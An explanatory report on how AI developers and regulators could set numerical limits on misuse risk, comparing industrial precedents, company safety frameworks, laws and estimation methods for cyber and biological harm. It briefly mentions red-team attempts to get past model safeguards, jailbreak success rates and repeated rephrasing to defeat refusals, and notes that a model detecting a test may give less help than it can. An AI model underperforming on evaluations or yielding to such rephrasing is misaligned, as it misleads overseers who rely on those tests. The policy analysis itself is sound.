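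The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the 1988 guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to meet the rules. It exempts some equipment for evacuating passengers from the probability requirements, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate reliability. AI regulators could similarly require specific safeguards and tests where they can't estimate the probability of misuse.

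The 2024 guidance also implements a requirement from Congress that manufacturers document how quickly pilots would need to respond to failures. Congress acted after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault in the flight controls within seconds. Despite the industry's excellent data, the calculation failed because it depended on how people would behave.

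### Applying the limits to AI misuse

Human behaviour matters far more when the danger is misuse. A reactor valve fails through wear, but a bank thief who meets one good safeguard will look for a weaker point to attack. Backups that would almost never fail together by chance may all fail when someone is trying to defeat them.

The nuclear commission recognised this problem in 1986, when it left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Instead, it specifies the kind of attackers a plant's guards must defeat, and tests the guards in mock attacks. The outside testers who tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards ran a similar kind of test. Such tests can show what a given attacker could achieve, but not how many attackers will try.

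AI developers also have much shorter records than aviation engineers, who started from years of accident statistics. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, and evidence about one version may be of little use for judging the next. This is one reason estimates of AI risk are weak. The nuclear rule for changes to existing plants is still useful for AI because it limits both the risk added by each change and the total risk.

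Airline passengers choose to fly and get most of the benefit. Many potential victims of AI misuse have never used the model, so HSE's stricter standard for the public is the better comparison. Victims may also live in a different country from the developer. British ministers could answer to Parliament for the risk at Canvey Island, but a Brazilian whose bank is attacked using an American company's model has no vote on its release.

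### Research with dangerous pathogens

The closest comparison is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other pathogen to learn how it might become more infectious or deadly. The work may help with vaccines, but an accident or deliberate release could harm people worldwide, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details in case somebody used them to cause a pandemic. After reviewing revised papers in March 2012, it backed publishing both, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6. Its members had no agreed probability of misuse, so they weighed the benefits and dangers by judgement.

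The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014. That year the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, put the risk from his own laboratory at less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than a million times higher. A government-commissioned analysis mostly compared the risks of different experiments with one another, because the data on laboratory mistakes were too poor to give reliable absolute probabilities.

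Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 without settling the dispute. They replaced it with case-by-case reviews, in which experts considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The second test is useful because people can often agree that one option is safer than another without agreeing on the probability of disaster for either.

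President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, to last until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy, as Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports. Politics played a large part. The theory that Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory had polarised the debate, according to WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for 'gain-of-function' research*. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took almost 15 months. A temporary pause can last a long time if nobody has to justify extending it.

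The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. It defines them by how they change a pathogen and asserts that in some clear cases the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy focuses on the possible consequences of the research, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that other projects that might make a pathogen more harmful face independent assessments. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) objected that existing safeguards worked and that the government should first identify the gap that another committee would fill.

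These rules resemble capability thresholds more than risk thresholds, because they restrict any work that fits a description. Officials can apply them without agreeing on a probability, but can't easily show that a ban prevents more harm than it causes. A mistaken ban on a type of experiment directly affects a fairly small number of laboratories, while mistakenly withholding a general-purpose AI model affects everyone who would have used it to write, program or study. Pathogen research is therefore a better precedent for limiting a model's most dangerous biological abilities to vetted users than for withholding the whole model.

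## What limits have AI developers and lawmakers written down?

Most written limits on AI, like the new pathogen policy, describe dangerous abilities and leave out the probability of harm. Many go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk "intolerable" unless they had adequately reduced it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises are voluntary, and each company can express its thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk or in some other way.

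Most developers define their limits by what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. Anterola and colleagues note that nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting a release.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares the rules on misuse in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

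| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Biological and chemical trigger | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A higher level covers new kinds of weapon | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does the whole job without people | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level covers significant but not severe harm |
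| Cyber trigger | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself. Critical: does this against many of the best-defended systems | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| What follows | Safeguards, with exemptions for vetted users | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tighter security, safeguards, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
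| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

None of the three companies states a probability of harm that it would refuse to accept.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared slightly older versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies, but the newer versions treat cyberattacks the same way. In its April revision, Google DeepMind added the lower biological level and recommended better protection against insiders and criminal groups who might steal a model. OpenAI's text is the oldest, and Constantin reported in August that the company was revising it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

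Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyber risk, which is surprising because the company withheld Mythos Preview in April over the danger of cyberattacks. An earlier version of the policy listed the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold for later, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. The company assesses cyber offence in a separate framework that it publishes to comply with California law. A company can evidently restrict a model without a threshold in its main policy, but readers of Anthropic's policy in March could not have predicted from it that the company would do so.

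Anthropic's higher biological level concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of Covid-19. A model reaches this level if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If a model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 8 million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, readers could disagree about whether the change was significant, because the chance would double and expected deaths would rise by 800 a year, but the chance would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

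Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its own recommendation regardless of what rivals do. The first version of its policy was stricter and committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

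Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The break-even probability rests on a similar comparison, but Anthropic does not have to quantify the benefits or the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both employees, approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk from rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve it.

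Only OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By that standard, the imaginary $50 billion bank attack would not be severe. A model that could carry out the attack might still cross a threshold, because OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, not on forecast losses. Crossing the highest threshold doesn't rule out public release either, since OpenAI released Astra despite designating it critical.

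Google DeepMind defines its thresholds in terms of expected harm but gives no figure for "severe scale". In a safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, the company described its estimates of harm as highly uncertain and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to study first. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, its staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this involves "some level of subjective analysis".

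It also recommends against the highest levels of protection from theft for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, because defenders could adapt to a stolen model and the extra security would slow innovation. It gives no figure for how many expected thefts the company would accept to avoid that slowdown.

Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's "high" cyber threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Suppose a model can break into a bank by itself, but only with techniques that every serious gang already uses cheaply. That ability alone would meet OpenAI's threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI, and it might add very little.

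Meta's policy linked thresholds to decisions most plainly, judging by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Meta would release a model that gave attackers no significant uplift, withhold one that did, and stop developing one that could uniquely enable a catastrophe. Outsiders can learn much more from this about what the company would do, but "significant" is again a matter of judgement.

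### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did put a number in the *Risk Management Framework* that it published in 2025. It would accept the risk of misuse if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are test requests that the model ought to refuse.

The 5% limit applies to the answer rate, which only measures how often a safeguard fails on a particular set of questions. To turn that rate into a probability of catastrophe, the company would also need to know how many criminals will ask, how much the answers help them, and how likely they are to succeed at everything else an attack involves.

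Suppose bank thieves send a model 10,000 requests for attack code in a year, and it answers 4% of them, or 400. If 1 in 100 answers contains a working attack that the thieves couldn't have found elsewhere, they get four. If each attack has an independent 1 in 40 chance of leading to a major theft, the chance of at least one major theft is about 10%.

If a more capable model answers only 1% of the same requests but half of its answers work, the thieves get 50 working attacks, and the chance of a major theft rises to about 72%. A model too weak to write any working attack could answer every request without adding to the risk. It would still fail xAI's test, while the more capable model, the most dangerous of the three, would pass by the widest margin.

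| Model | Answer rate | Working attacks | Chance of a major theft | xAI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to help | 100% | 0 | No increase | Fails |
| Moderately capable | 4% | 4 | 10% | Passes |
| Very capable | 1% | 50 | 72% | Passes |

The answer rate also depends on which requests the test's writers include. Suppose a model answers 20% of 100 cleverly disguised requests and 1% of 900 blatant ones. It has answered 29 out of 1,000, or 2.9%, and passes. If the test included only the disguised requests, the rate would be 20% and the model would fail. Attempts to trick OpenAI's Astra into helping with cyberattacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. That is over xAI's limit, but the comparison means little because OpenAI was testing deliberate trickery.

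A criminal can also rephrase a request and try again. If a model answers 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The limit has an advantage over words like "acceptable" and "significant" because testers can check whether a model meets it. It would be useful as a minimum standard for safeguards, alongside a separate judgement about how dangerous the answers would be.

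### Working back from a risk limit

To get a number that testers can check, it is better to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

For example, suppose a company will let the yearly chance of a $100 million bank theft rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. It expects 20 capable gangs to each try one serious attack with its model, and it expects its account checks to stop 18 of them. Each of the other two gangs can then have at most about a 0.05% chance of success. The company tests the model on a simulated bank, and its security staff think real banks are 20 times harder to rob. The capability threshold is therefore a 1% success rate against the simulated bank. Testers then only have to measure how often robberies succeed in the simulation.

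The threshold should also depend on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that is 1 for a public service and lower for trusted access. If vetting cut the number of gangs with access by 90%, the same risk limit would allow a 10% success rate in the simulation. A model that scored 5% would be too dangerous to release to the public but acceptable for vetted users.

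GovAI's researchers advise against estimating the risk afresh for each new model and releasing it whenever the estimate is below the limit, mainly because the estimates aren't reliable enough. If 200 gangs would try to use the model instead of 20, and the checks stopped the same share of them, the threshold should have been 0.1% instead of 1%. This error affects a capability threshold too, but the company can set the threshold months ahead, show its assumptions to outside experts, and leave a margin for mistakes. A company that recalculated the risk the week before a launch could bring the estimate below the limit without running any new tests, by assuming that real banks are 200 times harder to rob instead of 20 times.

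They don't want companies to ignore risk estimates, and think the estimates should influence decisions more directly if they become more reliable. They also think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

The method works only when there is enough evidence to make the conversion. Anterola and colleagues could produce illustrative figures for cyberattacks using their own assumptions about attackers, but they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

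### The case for explicit numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should state the probability and severity of harm they would accept. Every company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. If the level is only implicit in the company's choice of safeguards, outsiders have trouble judging whether it is too high. A written number also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. If Anthropic had published a limit of 1 in 10,000 in 2023 and changed it to 1 in 1,000 in 2026, everyone could have seen that it was accepting ten times the risk. It is much harder to tell how much the actual revisions to its safety framework changed the risk it accepts.

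Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of scientific knowledge.

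The scores are a rough guide. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that companies may behave better or worse than their documents suggest. Several companies have since revised the graded policies. But the researchers published their reasoning for each score, and their point about tolerance still applies to the newer Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies.

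They would pair each danger sign with a required level of protection. For instance, if a model robs the simulated bank in 1% of attempts, its safeguards might have to stop 99% of expert attempts to misuse it. If the company couldn't achieve that, it would have to pause. xAI's answer rate could serve as the required level of protection in such a pair.

Numbers also make companies' limits easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues warn that when thresholds are too different to compare, a company can release models under weaker conditions than its rivals while claiming to keep similar promises. One company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 billion attack and another only a 1 in 100,000 chance, yet both could write that they reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Even very rough figures would show the difference.

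The main danger of explicit numbers is that people will trust them too much. A company could announce that its model met a limit of 1 in 10,000 even though its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Koessler and her colleagues' approach largely avoids this problem if the company publishes both the risk limit and the assumptions that connect it to the capability threshold. Other researchers could then dispute the claim that real banks are 20 times harder to rob. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't include such a calculation in their policies.

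### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts an incident as catastrophic if a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for still larger harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses the legal definition in a separate compliance framework.

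The law sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. It applies to a "foreseeable and material risk", which could reasonably include the security staff's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion attack. It is unclear whether it would include a 1 in 100,000 chance. The definition also covers cyberattacks and thefts only if a model carries them out without meaningful human supervision, so it might not cover $50 billion of damage caused by a criminal who directed the bank model at every step.

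SB 53 mostly makes developers publish and follow their own rules. A large developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, issue a report when it releases a new model, and notify the state of serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to meet these duties and the European ones. Developers decide whether to release a model and don't need official approval.

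The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. If restricting the bank model would cost the company $200 million, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to restrict. The rule may also discourage developers from stating explicit numerical limits. A company that promised to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 could be taken to court over whether it did, and it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to manage risk "appropriately".

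New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53, because it would have banned developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53 and left the release decision to developers.

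A ban on unreasonable risk would have introduced a kind of break-even test. In a 1947 American negligence case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If a court applied his formula to the bank model, a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion attack would make unrestricted release unreasonable, since the expected loss is $1 billion and restricting access costs $200 million. Release would still be unreasonable if the court counted only the $500 million of expected harm that the restriction prevents. With a $50 billion attack, the expected loss is only $50 million, so release would be reasonable. The court would have had to estimate the probability, probably only after an attack, when most people find it hard to believe that the odds were ever as low as 1 in 1,000.

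### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet these duties by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The code comes closer to requiring a risk threshold than any other rule now in force. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may express these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of percentages and euros.

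Signatories also divide each risk into tiers, which must be measurable, defined by capability, and include at least one that their models haven't yet reached. They must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable, allow a safety margin for errors, and go ahead only if they judge the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a company might write. Its sample tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that the code doesn't prescribe this threshold and that the sample safeguards may not be sufficient. A company could choose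 80 hours instead of eight and still satisfy the requirement for a measurable tier, so the regulator would have to judge whether the choice was sensible.

The developer makes the first decision in Europe too, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to overrule it by ordering the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, three times the cost of restricting the bank model. That is a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million penalty, provided the Commission is willing to impose such a fine.

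### Proposals in Congress

No federal law in the United States sets a limit on the risk of AI misuse. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 relied on export controls, and officials published no standard for how much risk would justify a recall. Members of Congress have since made three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could keep stronger laws.

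They differ in who has to act before the public gets a model:

- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would make the decision every time.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer could go ahead unless the government stepped in to block the model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

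In June, Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal for federal rules, which would require developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the results, and answer to a new agency with the power to act on its findings. The risks include offensive cyber operations, for which Anthropic's main policy has no threshold. The rules would apply to Anthropic itself, so its support is some evidence that developers could accept them, though paperwork burdens a large company less than a small competitor.

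The strongest argument for requiring approval is that a company that makes money from a release shouldn't be the only judge of its danger to others. Approval also works before the harm occurs, unlike a fine. But officials have their own biases. People will blame them if they approve the bank model and thieves use it to rob a bank, but if they refuse, few people will hear about the software flaws that engineers would have found with it. Without a written limit, a regulator would probably come to demand proof of safety, which no developer can provide.

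A numerical risk limit in the law would help, because officials could cite it when they approved a model that carried some risk. They could follow Britain's approach and set one level of risk above which they would always refuse a model, and a lower one below which they would approve it without further argument. A deadline would also help, because a three-month delay in approving the bank model would cost honest users about $50 million.

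## How well can the probability of misuse be estimated?

A limit such as 1 in 10,000 is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. For cyberattacks, researchers can start from crimes that have already happened. For biological attacks, they have almost no past cases to count, so they rely on experts' judgement and laboratory trials. Companies mostly report their conclusions in words such as "low" rather than as probabilities.

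### Cybercrime, route by route

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten routes, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each route, they estimate the expected extra harm per year if the public could use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the estimates and adjust for the type of release.

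The route closest to the imaginary bank model is account takeover, in which criminals trick people out of their passwords and use their accounts. The calculation goes like this:

1. Without AI, criminals make 80 million attempts a year. One in ten succeeds, at a cost of $10,000 each, so the baseline harm is $80 billion.
2. The AI model lets criminals make 20% more attempts, which is another 16 million.
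3. The extra attempts succeed 12% of the time, because the AI model also makes them slightly more convincing. That gives 1.92 million more successes and $19.2 billion of extra harm.
4. The $19.2 billion is for a public service. Other types of release have a multiplier, which is 2 for open weights and 0.001 for trusted access.

| Type of release | Extra harm from account takeover | Extra harm from all ten routes |
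|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $38.4 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $19.2 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with strong filters | $11.5 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | $19 million | $320 million |
| Staff only | About zero | Under $10 million |

Steps 2 and 3 count only the additional attempts, so no baseline needs to be subtracted. But they leave out existing criminals who start using the AI model. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the total would be 96 million attempts × 12% × $10,000, or $115.2 billion. Subtracting the $80 billion baseline leaves $35.2 billion, nearly twice the published figure. The paper's general formula allows for this effect, but its worked figures don't include it.

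Almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from four routes that need little skill, including account takeover and ordinary malware. The rarest and largest attacks add almost nothing to the total. For a national-scale compromise costing $10 billion, the paper assumes 12 attempts a year without AI and 2% more with it, and gives the extra attempts a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The AI model would therefore cause one additional success about every 4,000 years. If the extra attempts succeeded 10% of the time, as the paper assumes existing ones do, the model would cause one every 42 years.

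Anterola and colleagues chose the low figure because they doubt that Mythos Preview helps much with attacks that need rare access and long concealment. That is plausible, but the number most relevant to a catastrophic bank attack is therefore an assumption. This route contributes so little to the total that a hundredfold error in the figure would barely change it.

### The quality of the inputs

The whole calculation depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced it in 2026 after reviewing 27 earlier estimates. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and combined the results with global spending on cybersecurity. The estimate leaves out the cost of stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

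Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth as much. Most of the difference is probably real but unreported harm, since many victims don't file complaints and most live outside the United States. Even if $16.6 billion were the world total, the same method would give about $2.3 billion of extra harm from public access.

The figures for individual routes, such as 80 million attempts at account takeover, are much weaker. Anterola and colleagues chose them to make the ten routes add up to $500 billion, not by counting attempts. They call the large share from low-skill crime a modelling choice.

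The paper assumes that an extra attack on a large company has a 60% chance of success. This figure comes from a test range, a simulated corporate network in which an attack needs 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten.

This is doubtful. With only ten runs, the true success rate on the range could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Success also rises with the computing power that testers allow, and the AI model is given a fixed way into the network, while real attackers have to find their own. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied experts' estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Using 8.4% would cut the estimated extra harm on the two large-company routes from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

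The release multipliers have the least support, because the paper cites no evidence for them. Under trusted access, they range from 0.001 for low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass the vetting, to 0.09 for governments that can pose as legitimate customers. Checking the multipliers would require data on how often vetting lets a criminal through, how often jailbreaks work and how often thieves take over approved accounts. AI companies have some of this data and could give it to auditors.

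The calculation counts no benefit to defenders from AI, which raises the total. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the total would drop from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The total is also a sum over routes to misuse, so it is lower if some routes were never listed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

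Past crime figures are only a rough check on the paper's estimates. By the paper's numbers, even an AI model that never completed the test range would add about $50 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, so that cost should already have risen by about 10%. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter in 2025, but they had risen by about a third in 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking, so the 2025 increase is weak evidence of AI's effect.

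Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access. They find that it would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, whichever estimate of cybercrime they use. Their calculation supports this, but $1 billion is only 0.2% of the estimated harm from cybercrime. Even much weaker public models would exceed that limit, so it can't help a company decide which models to withhold.

### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

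The same formula applies to biological attacks, but researchers can't observe any of its three inputs. There have been practically no sophisticated attacks in the modern era, so the yearly number of attempts and their rate of success are guesses, and the death toll is hypothetical. Errors could go uncorrected for decades because there are so few attacks to check the estimates against, whereas crime surveys will eventually reveal a bad estimate of phishing.

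An attack has several stages. Some depend on information, and others on materials and laboratory skill. AI models have so far helped most with information. Suppose an amateur has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of getting the laboratory work right, for an overall chance of 0.5%. Perfect planning advice would only double that, to 1%. Help that raised the laboratory chance to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten, to 5%.

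The difficult stages of an attack offer less protection if an attacker has several ways around them, and laboratory automation may make them easier. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. No test covers a whole attack while also leaving room for scores to rise and allowing outsiders to repeat it. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence needed to set a threshold without giving a number.

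A company has to decide whether to release its model, and informed people's rough estimate of the probability of misuse is better than no estimate, although leaving the number out is more honest than inventing one.

### Turning judgement into probabilities

*A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) sets out six steps for estimating the risk of misuse. Analysts describe an attack, break it into stages, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests of the relevant AI abilities, estimate how much a model with a given score on those tests would help an attacker, and combine the results.

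Many of the estimates come from experts, often through the Delphi method. Each expert gives an estimate privately, sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and then revises. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to dominate and lets a junior specialist with a good argument change the result.

Suppose five experts put a gang's chance of breaking into a bank's network at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is about 19% and the median is 10%, so how analysts combine the answers can change the estimate by a factor of about two.

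Analysts then ask experts for a range at each stage and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a bank robbery has three stages, and the experts' best guess for the chance of success at each is 10%, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between about 3.3% and 30%. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.1%. If the errors at the three stages are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the simulated results fall between about 0.015% and 0.7%, and the average is 0.2%.

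The errors probably aren't independent, since an expert who overrates a bank's defences at one stage is likely to overrate them at the next. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range widens to between 0.004% and 2.7%, and the average rises to about 0.7%. Expected harm depends on the average, so the security staff's estimate could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 140 even if nobody changes their best guess about any stage.

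Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. As Anterola and colleagues note, human experts estimated AI's effect on only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The study also used language models prompted to act as experts. These simulated experts cost little and can answer many questions, but they have learned from much the same texts, so their agreement is weak evidence. The study based its estimates partly on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The best models now score about 93% on Cybench, so it can no longer be used to measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

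### A forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, published a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the yearly chance that human action, deliberate or accidental, would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people.

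| Condition | Median expert's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts estimated that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined with keeping capable models proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, would remove more than 90% of the added risk.

An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14% instead of 3%. These risks are large by the standards of any industry that limits its risks, but they are estimates for a world in which such AI exists, not for the effect of one company's release.

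Most of the experts thought AI would not reach the specified level until after 2030. Testing by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April 2025, so the 1.5% estimate, taken literally, applied before the survey came out.

But the mistake also casts doubt on the estimate. Experts who didn't expect this ability until the next decade may have imagined it arriving in a world with other powerful tools, and some might have lowered their figure on learning that an existing chatbot could pass the test. The forecast is good evidence that informed people consider the added risk well above 1 in a million, but much weaker evidence that the figure is 1.5% rather than 0.5%.

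### Uplift trials

Researchers can measure part of the probability of misuse directly with an uplift trial, in which they give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, set them the same task, and compare the results. In 2024 the think tank RAND found no statistically significant difference between the biological attack plans of teams with and without AI.

Anthropic has run its own trials, in which participants write plans and specialists grade them. According to Anterola and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and the company gave no margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance. An AI model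 that detects that it is being tested may also give less help than it could. For Mythos Preview in April, no plan was both greatly improved by the AI model and likely to succeed.

Because a written plan is still far from a working weapon, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, over eight weeks in mid-2025. The results, published in February 2026, showed that 5.2% of participants with AI (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and pooling the results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the trial couldn't rule out either a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

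Another trial published that month tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The two trials suggest that, in 2025, AI gave novices a lot of knowledge but much less practical skill.

The trial's result is mildly reassuring about amateurs in 2025. But participants used models that are now well over a year old, and a trial of novices can't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. No trial can measure how many people would try to make a weapon, either, and the risk depends heavily on that number. AI help that doubles the chance of success is far more dangerous if a hundred groups attempt an attack than if nobody does.

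### Misuse that developers have seen

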